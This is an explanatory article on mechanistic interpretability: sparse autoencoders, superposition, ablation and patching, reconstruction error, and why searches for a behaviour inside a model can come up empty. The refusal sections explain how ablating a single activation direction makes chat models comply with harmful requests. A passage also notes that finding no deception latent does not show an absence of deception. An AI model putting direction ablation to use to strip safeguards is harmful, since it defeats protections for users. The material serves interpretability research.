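# Behaviors that current interpretability tools cannot locate in any feature

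## What does it mean to locate a behavior inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers write the procedure that trains a language model, but not the algorithm the model learns, so they can't read source code to find out why it declines one request and answers another. Researchers instead record the numbers inside the running network, break them into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this cycle decomposition, description and validation.

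A search for a behavior inside a model succeeds when it finds a feature or a circuit that accounts for the behavior. A feature is a variable that the model represents and uses, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one behavior. Many searches find neither, so the model visibly does something that none of the parts produced by the tools can account for. Judging such a failure requires knowing what the tools examine and what would have counted as success.

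### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Most language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector. The vector that the network computes for one token at one layer is an activation. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ on entering layer $l$, then Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the layer's work as two additions:

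$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each layer only adds to the running vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

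Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. Its heads work in parallel, each copying information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into that of the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added their output to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

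### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Neurons were the natural first place to look. In image classifiers, researchers found neurons that respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Language models were less obliging. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count for GPT-2, an early language model with about 307,000 neurons: the later model GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance of a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. (Some researchers now argue that neurons are more readable than such counts suggest.)

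One explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation contains $a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. Under this hypothesis, combining concepts means adding their vectors, and a stronger concept has a longer vector. A feature's direction doesn't have to line up with a single neuron and can span thousands of them. When many features are spread out this way, each neuron carries a small piece of many features and looks polysemantic.

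Superposition is a further hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in small networks where they had chosen the features themselves. Each network compressed a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tried to recover the original:

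$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. The network had five features and two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were usually active. When features were usually absent, it represented more than two by using overlapping directions.

The price is interference. If the directions have length one, reading off feature $i$ gives

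$$W_i^\top h = x_i + \sum_{k \neq i} x_k \cos\theta_{ik}$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $k$. The sum is noise from other features. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so one fully active neighbor adds cos 72°, about 0.31, to the reading for a feature that is absent. A negative bias $b$ lets ReLU cut a reading that small to zero. Two active neighbors add 0.62, which is much harder to tell from a real signal. Hence the scheme pays off only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active together.

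Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the linear hypothesis, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts that way. The success of tools that assume concepts are directions supports the weak version. The strong version is false for some models, and some concepts take the form of curves. Researchers have observed superposition in toy networks, but it is still unclear whether it occurs in large ones or is merely a useful assumption about them.

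### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model does mix many sparse features into one vector, the obvious next step is to unmix them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on activations collected from the first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form of it. Take an activation $x$ with $D$ dimensions and a dictionary of $M$ learned units, called latents, where $M$ is much larger than $D$. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

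$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the few survivors:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$, the $j$th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction for latent $j$, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that latent is active. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ small. An older variant replaces the TopK step with a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ in the training loss, which pushes most entries of $z$ toward zero. Both variants leave a reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ that is large enough to matter.

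Sparsity makes it possible for individual latents to be meaningful. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if every latent could be active all the time, one could rotate the whole set of directions and reconstruct the activations just as well, so no single direction could be called the right one. Most rotations destroy sparsity, so requiring it narrows the choice of directions but does not settle it. When two features always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone does not favor separating them. The loss also includes no term for the model's behavior. A latent therefore may or may not match a feature.

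A transcoder has almost the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Its loss might be $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$, for instance, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's prediction. Because a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, while an SAE describes the network's state at one point, researchers can substitute the transcoder's latents for the layer and trace which latents feed into which others.

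### From a latent to a tested claim

Training produces latents without labels, and there are too many for people to interpret by hand. The usual method is to show a language model some texts on which a latent is strongly active and others on which it is not, and ask what the first set has in common. To score the answer, Peng and colleagues describe having a language model mark new texts for the presence of the proposed concept, then measuring how well the marks agree with the latent's actual activity.

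A high score shows little more than that the label predicts when the latent is active. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Researchers can also find plausible descriptions for randomly chosen directions. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled activations to predict some property, can also mislead, because they can succeed by using information that the activations contain but the model never uses.

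So the label needs a causal test, and there are three common ones. Ablation removes the part, by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on some unrelated prompt. For a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one, removal means subtracting whatever the activation has along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

Steering does the reverse by adding the direction at a chosen strength, $x' = x + \alpha \hat{r}$. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of Italy is", inserting some of the resulting activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so it does not show where the model encodes that the answer should be a city.

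Patching yields a convenient number. Let $m$ be a measure of the behavior, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Take a clean run that shows the behavior and a corrupted run that does not, and patch the clean activations into the corrupted run. Zhao defines the recovered share as

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

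A value near 1 means the patched activations restore almost all of the behavior, and a value near 0 means they restore almost none. All three interventions can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, so careful studies repeat them on many prompts and compare their effects with those of random directions.

### Three demands

A researcher should meet three requirements before saying that a behavior is located in some part of a model. These requirements cover most of what people mean by "located."

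- **Activity.** The part is active when the behavior occurs.
- **Influence.** Changing the part changes the behavior.
- **Exclusivity.** Nothing outside the part suffices to produce the behavior.

It is easy to check whether a latent is active, but activity is weak evidence that the latent causes a behavior. Suppose a latent is active on every request about explosives, and the model refuses every such request. The latent might drive the refusal, or it might represent the topic and feed some other computation. Ablating or steering the latent distinguishes these cases by testing whether it influences the refusal.

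Exclusivity is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which researchers often measure by ablating everything outside a circuit and seeing what share of the model's performance remains. High faithfulness shows that the circuit can produce the behavior, but something else in the model may be able to produce it too. Zhao notes that several circuits may implement the same behavior. Testing exclusivity means removing the candidate, leaving everything else in place, and looking for the behavior on as wide a range of prompts as possible. Since nobody can try every prompt, exclusivity can only be shown for a stated set of prompts.

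Refusal is a good test case because there is strong evidence that a direction in a model's activations influences it. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the direction that worked best on held-out prompts. Ablating it at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model asked for the benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues called the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

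*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) then widened the set of prompts to include other requests that models decline, such as those that are incomplete, call for abilities the models lack, or treat them as human. The team computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three chat models. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along nearly any of them induced refusal. On 200 prompts chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half, steering Google's Gemma along any of the 11 raised refusals to 92 percent or more, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals to only about two thirds in Meta's Llama and left the rate unchanged in Alibaba's Qwen. If many different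 directions can each induce refusal, then inducing refusal does not show that it happens in any one of them.

Ablating the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests. The safety direction is active and affects refusals, but something outside it also produces them. On a pooled test set, the same ablation turned only 2 to 14 percent of refusals into answers, depending on the model. That is less than one would expect given the near-disappearance of safety refusals, so it is uncertain how many refusals come from outside the safety direction. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70 to 87 percent of refusals into answers, which points to a large shared component, but between an eighth and a third of the refusals remained.

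A defender of the single direction can fairly reply that the original claim concerned harmful instructions, and that asking a user for missing details is a different behavior. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "refusal", and a claim to have located a behavior means little until we know which behavior and which prompts it covers.

### How ablation can mislead

Measuring influence by ablation can make a component that is important in the intact model look dispensable, because other components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer while a model was recalling facts, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but noisy and incomplete compensation for individual attention heads in several models.

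Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair was there all along. They asked four chat models to judge simple statements true or false and found that one or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, had the main influence on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core they turned it down by degrees. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the core keeps its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it takes the value it would have on the matching statement of the opposite kind, and at $\lambda = 0$ it sits halfway. Within that range, the contribution of a later part $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line:

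$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A part with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core in the undamaged model. When the core is weakened, this opposition fades or reverses, which in an ablation study would look like another part compensating for the damage. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team had selected directions whose weights involve words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for the whole network. Still, the straight line also predicted the results at doses the team had left out of the fit, which is hard to explain if the parts switch on only after damage.

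In the same experiment, swapping the core to its opposite value removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's total effect on the verdict, so the core influenced the verdict but was not the only part that did. Some of the remaining effect presumably came from the counterweights as they shifted.

Other backups may really be idle until needed. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and coworkers on refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. A search limited to features active in ordinary runs would miss them, and so would one that ablates one part at a time.

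### Four reasons for an empty search

Suppose a model certainly shows a behavior, but a researcher goes through its latents and finds none that even influences that behavior. This result has at least four possible explanations.

The tool may have missed a feature that exists. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a rare feature contributes so little to the reconstruction error that training may never assign it one. Such misses are common. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers looking for a particular useful concept more often than not find no small set of latents that encodes it. If a probe detects the concept in the same activations where no latent does, the dictionary probably has a gap, though the model may not use what the probe found.

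The feature may also exist but not be a direction. An SAE reconstructs every activation as a sum of directions, so a variable with some other shape will show up as fragments or not at all, and a larger dictionary may not help.

A behavior may also depend on many parts of the model. A model can divide a representation among attention heads or across layers, while an SAE trained at one layer covers only that layer. Removing any one part then has little effect. Removing several together can have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues saw this in the models with two core neurons, where shifting both at low doses moved the later parts by more than the sum of shifting each alone.

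The last explanation is that the researcher searched the wrong layer, data or dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and coworkers finding that SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data have them. Token position also matters. Joad and colleagues read their latents at the token just before the model's reply, but they note evidence that directions related to harmfulness already appear in earlier layers, at the end of the user's message. Sometimes no suitable SAE is available. Joad and colleagues found no public one for the exact version of Qwen they had steered, so they left that model out of the latent analysis.

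The model may also have no such variable and get its results from concepts that match no human label. In that case the SAE has worked as intended, and the search is empty because researchers looked for the wrong concepts. An empty search does not support this conclusion, though an overseer would often like to reach it because "no latent for deception" sounds so much like "no deception". Zhao points out that a model may well use a variable that no latent in the dictionary matches cleanly, and that a negative result is most informative when its author states the search procedure and the measure of success. Others can check and extend a finding such as "Zeroing any single latent in this layer-20 dictionary, at the token before the reply, changes the refusal rate on these 200 prompts by less than two points", but no number of such findings would establish that the model has no refusal feature.

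## How much do the learned features leave unexplained, and what does the remainder contain?

A search through an SAE's latents covers only the part of each activation that the latents reconstruct. The rest is the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which anyone with the model and the SAE can compute. Researchers measure its size in several ways, and the same SAE can look nearly complete on one measure and badly deficient on another. Determining what the error contains is harder than measuring its size.

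### Variance unexplained

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Given many activations with mean $\bar{x}$, it is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. Some papers call this quantity normalized mean squared error. Others report one minus it as variance explained or $R^2$.

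Suppose the mean activation is zero and one activation is the sum of two latents at right angles, with strengths 3 and 1, and an error of length 1 at right angles to both. The squared lengths add up to 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the error is 1/11 of the total, about 9 percent. The error's length is the square root of that fraction, about 30 percent of the activation's length. The weaker latent also accounts for 1/11 of the total. An SAE that lacked it would leave 2/11 unexplained, about 18 percent, and this fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would be the same whether the latent represented a comma or a plan to lie.

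In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 percent was therefore unexplained, and an error vector with 35 percent of an activation's squared length is about 59 percent as long as the activation.

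A low FVU alone doesn't make an SAE useful. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. FVU can also improve while the SAE preserves less of the model's behavior. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal blog post and so only light evidence, describes this happening in middle layers as scale grew at fixed sparsity. The post attributes the effect to changes in the variance of the activations. Variance is the denominator of FVU, so FVU falls when variance grows faster than the error.

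### Loss recovered

A more direct test is to see how well the model works with the SAE in place. Researchers run the model, replace the activation at one layer with $\hat{x}$, let the later layers finish, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Papers then often convert this spliced loss to a percentage:

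$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. If the original loss is 2.0, the spliced loss is 2.3 and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is 10, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.3/8, or about 96 percent.

That percentage makes the SAE look better than it is because the baseline is a model that ablation has left barely able to predict text. A loss of 10 means giving the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 22,000, and almost any reconstruction does better. The SAE's increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.3 lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 percent to 10 percent, a drop of about a quarter. If a milder form of ablation had given a baseline loss of 5, the same SAE would have scored 90 percent. Readers can't calculate the 0.3 increase in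 loss from the percentage alone.

Even the raw increase in loss needs interpreting, because an extra half unit means far more damage to a good model than to a bad one. Models get from a loss of 5.0 to 4.5 early in training, but getting from 2.0 to 1.5 may take vastly more data and computation.

### Loss measured in compute

One can instead estimate how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the spliced loss, because loss falls predictably as compute increases. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.3 when the loss is near 2.0, the SAE in the example would raise the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, despite recovering 96 percent of the loss.

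Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in had the same loss as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites this result as an example of how SAEs degrade a model's performance, and proposes adapting the language model to the SAE. But this changes the model slightly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to inspect the original.

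The compute measure requires the losses of a family of smaller models, which outsiders often lack. Nobody knows how loss depends on the number of features captured, so the 10 percent figure does not imply that 90 percent of GPT-4's features are missing. A model might still predict most common tokens after losing most of its features, or it might get much worse after losing a few important ones. The figure also covers only one SAE at one layer. Tracing a circuit usually takes several SAEs, and their errors can compound.

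An SAE's dictionary may still help with a particular task even if it makes the model worse at predicting text, but testing this requires measurements on tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, object that most earlier work tracked proxy metrics "with unclear practical relevance", and they score SAEs on eight measures.

### Whether larger dictionaries would close the gap

If the error consisted only of features that a dictionary had no room for, enough latents should remove it. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of SAEs trained on GPT-4, where $C$ is the compute spent on training the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining compute:

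$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

Doubling the compute reduces the second term by only 6 percent, and halving the term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The constant 0.09 does not shrink with more compute. An SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 ($C = 1$) would leave about 15 percent of the variance unexplained, if the curve held that far beyond the data.

A separate fit, to SAEs trained until they stopped improving, gives a floor that depends on the number $k$ of latents allowed to be active at once:

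$$\text{floor}(k) = e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

The floor is about 20 percent of the variance for $k = 32$ and 16 percent for $k = 512$. The two fits give quite different floors, so neither estimate is very reliable. Still, adding a constant term substantially improved the fit in both kinds of experiment, though Gao and colleagues had not been sure there should be one. They suggest that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features. The extreme case would be unstructured noise, which extra latents barely help to reconstruct.

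Part of the gap comes from missing features, and Templeton and colleagues identified some of them. For each of several hundred concepts, they ran a short prompt through Claude and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described those latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

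Frequency explained much of the pattern. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency in the text passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to be more likely than not to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

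The reconstruction may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing latent therefore makes a concept harder to find by name, but does not always make the reconstruction less accurate. It is also unclear whether the frequency rule reflects a limit of the SAE or of Claude. Claude and its SAEs learned from similar mixtures of text, so concepts that were rare for the SAE were also rare for Claude, which may never have formed separate features for some of them.

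In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah likened very rare features to dark matter. Claude had information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the SAE's dictionary had latents only for some of the city's neighborhoods. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. This estimate assumes that each place has its own feature rather than being represented by a combination of more common ones. SAEs find the most common features first, and better SAEs find rarer ones, but unless SAEs become far more efficient, they may never find features below some frequency. Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

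### Predicting the error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the error directly. It uses "dark matter" for all the variance that an SAE fails to explain, which is not the same as Olah's rare features. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably never appear in the paper's sample of about 247,000 tokens. Such features can matter in that sample only collectively, if there are so many of them that each token tends to involve a few.

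They studied three models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The text was 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public dataset. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs rebuild early tokens unusually well. They then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

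One regression predicts the size of an SAE's error from the activation $x$, by finding the vector $a$ that brings $a^\top x$ as close as possible to the squared length of the error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. On held-out activations, it explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in error size at most layers, and less in the first and last few. Token identity, activation length and the model's loss were much worse predictors, although token identity did better in the first few layers. SAEs of different widths also make large errors on the same tokens, and multiplying a small SAE's error by one constant gives a good estimate of a larger SAE's error on each one.

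We would expect this regularity if the error is itself a sum of features. Take two perpendicular features, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which have strengths 3 and 1 whenever they occur, and set $a = 3y_1 + y_2$. If both occur, $a^\top x$ and the squared length are both 9 + 1 = 10. If only $y_1$ occurs, both are 9. The match is exact for any number of such features, but becomes less exact when their directions overlap or their strengths vary. For whole activations, the squared length can be predicted this way almost perfectly, which is some support for treating them as sums of features.

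A second regression tries to predict the error vector itself, by finding the matrix $B$ that brings $Bx$ closest to $x - \hat{x}$. It explained 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and the errors of wider SAEs were harder to predict. $B$ does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10 percent too short. If it only lengthened them, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was around 0.5.

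With $B$ in hand, every activation splits into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

As the dictionaries grew wider, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed almost constant, even on individual tokens, as long as the average number of active latents stayed the same. In some other layers it fell a little as width increased. Allowing more latents to be active also reduced it. Extending these trends suggests that a very wide SAE would still have a fixed amount of nonlinear error, plus some linear error that further widening would not remove.

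### What "linearly predictable" means

A linear regression that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation $x$ can show which directions the SAE neglects, but not what they represent or whether they carry separate sparse features. Suppose an activation contains two features at right angles, and the SAE has a latent for only one. The error is then the whole of the other feature, and the matrix that projects $x$ onto that feature's direction predicts it perfectly. A missing feature can therefore produce linearly predictable error, but so can other things. An SAE that always output zero would have an error equal to $x$, which the identity matrix would predict perfectly. A dense signal confined to a few dimensions would be just as predictable.

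Likewise, nonlinear error doesn't imply that the model uses nonlinear representations, because an SAE can produce it from linear features. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent stays at zero until its score passes a threshold. Suppose a feature's latent stays at zero when the feature's strength is below 1 and is accurate above that. The error is then 0 at strength 0, 0.5 at strength 0.5, and 0 again at strength 3. No straight line fits those points, although the feature is an ordinary direction.

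Engels and colleagues looked for signs that the two kinds of error differ. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of the larger Gemma, where linear and nonlinear error were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59 percent for nonlinear error. When a language model labeled the new latents, its labels predicted their activity about 5 percentage points better for linear error than for nonlinear error. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error.

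These differences are all in the same direction, but none is large. Both new SAEs left more than half of their input unexplained, so the linear error does not consist simply of features that more latents would capture.

Adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction reduced the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part. The nonlinear error may well be an artifact of the SAE, but the later layers either use what it contains or work less well without it.

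Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error. First, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation while keeping the number of active latents the same. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear part. Second, they used the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the network that feed into layer 20. These outputs predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but the team cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this because they used that output to compute the nonlinear error.

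### Whether the errors are pathological

Earlier in 2024 a different result had caused some alarm. If SAE errors were like random noise, replacing an activation with its reconstruction should do about as much harm as replacing it with a random point the same distance away. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tried both on 2 million tokens with GPT-2 small and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The yardstick was the KL divergence, which compares the model's original probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$ over all possible next tokens $t$:

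$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Gurnee preferred KL divergence to loss because loss depends only on the probability of the true next token. Two models can give that token the same probability but assign different probabilities to all the others.

SAE reconstructions of the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random points at the same distance from the original activation. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so the reconstructions' shorter length doesn't explain the gap. Errors accumulating across tokens don't explain it either, because the gap stayed above a factor of two when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The effect varied widely between tokens. At layer 6, the reconstruction changed the predictions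 about as much as a typical one of 500 random points for some tokens, and far more for others.

The post suggested that random points may have been a poor comparison. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and later layers mostly ignore the rest, a random vector has about half its squared length in dimensions where it has little effect, while an SAE's errors stay in the dimensions that matter. One commenter read the result as tentative support for SAEs. The commenter argued that a random vector lies almost at right angles to every direction that later layers read, so it changes each reading by a tiny amount that the network can suppress. An SAE that found the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its whole error in a few readings.

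Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, confirmed that the choice of random direction matters. GPT-2 small was much less sensitive to directions chosen uniformly than to ones drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations. But they moved each activation $x$ toward another point $x'$ by adding a multiple of $x' - x$, which subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this subtraction makes a direction appear to affect the model more than it does. They instead used the difference between two random draws, neither of which was the original activation.

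Compared with that baseline, the SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful. At layer 6, SAEs of different sparsity all had errors about as harmful as the random shifts. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain the variation. Engels and colleagues later said the effect had disappeared, which is a bit stronger than the layer-by-layer results support.

The correction removes the pathology, but GPT-2 still predicts exactly as much worse with the SAE in place as it did before. The result also does little to show what the error contains. An error made of real features would behave like a difference between two activations, but so did random vectors with the right covariance, which contain no features.

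### Missing features, dense structure or artifacts

Engels and colleagues propose a simple account of the sources of error. Suppose an activation is a sum of features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a remainder $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ that has no sparse description. The SAE learns imperfect copies, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$, of the $m$ commonest features. Then

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{artifacts of the SAE}}$$

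If unlearned features make up much of the error, an SAE should do better when it has fewer subjects to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs at layer 20 of the same two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of text, all of it medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every level of sparsity. They also recovered more of the loss and left less linear error, so the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. Some latents matched specific concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

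This is good evidence that a general dictionary runs out of capacity, but it probably overstates how much a narrow one would gain in ordinary use. Of the roughly 195,000 examples, 183,000 came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and the team put every example in a uniform format so that the SAE wouldn't use latents on layout. A specialized SAE also helps only someone who knows in advance which subject it should cover.

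Adding latents doesn't solve the problem of dense structure, which is information present on nearly every token. Gurnee's example is a token's position in the text, which GPT-2 small encodes in about 20 dimensions. Representing it accurately would take about 20 active latents on every token. With a limit of 32 active latents per token, that would leave 12 for everything else, so representing position badly may give the SAE a lower total error, which is what it is trained to minimize. The error floor in the GPT-4 fits fell as the limit rose, which is what dense information would produce.

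SAEs learn some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, even though training encourages sparsity. These latents have functions in the model's computation and are not just training noise. They track the structure of the text in early layers, its meaning in middle layers, and the upcoming output in the last layers. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse dictionary. That should lower the FVU and free latents for other uses, though researchers would still have to work out what the channel represents.

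The main evidence for artifacts is the nonlinear error. To test where this error comes from, Engels and colleagues used an SAE's own outputs as stand-in activations, since they knew what those contained, and passed them through the SAE again. They hid some latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the stand-in activations to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate artifacts. The amount of dense structure inferred from the regressions had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to imitate it. For artifacts, the same correlation was 0.90. These results suggest that nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE, and linear error mostly from missing features and dense structure together.

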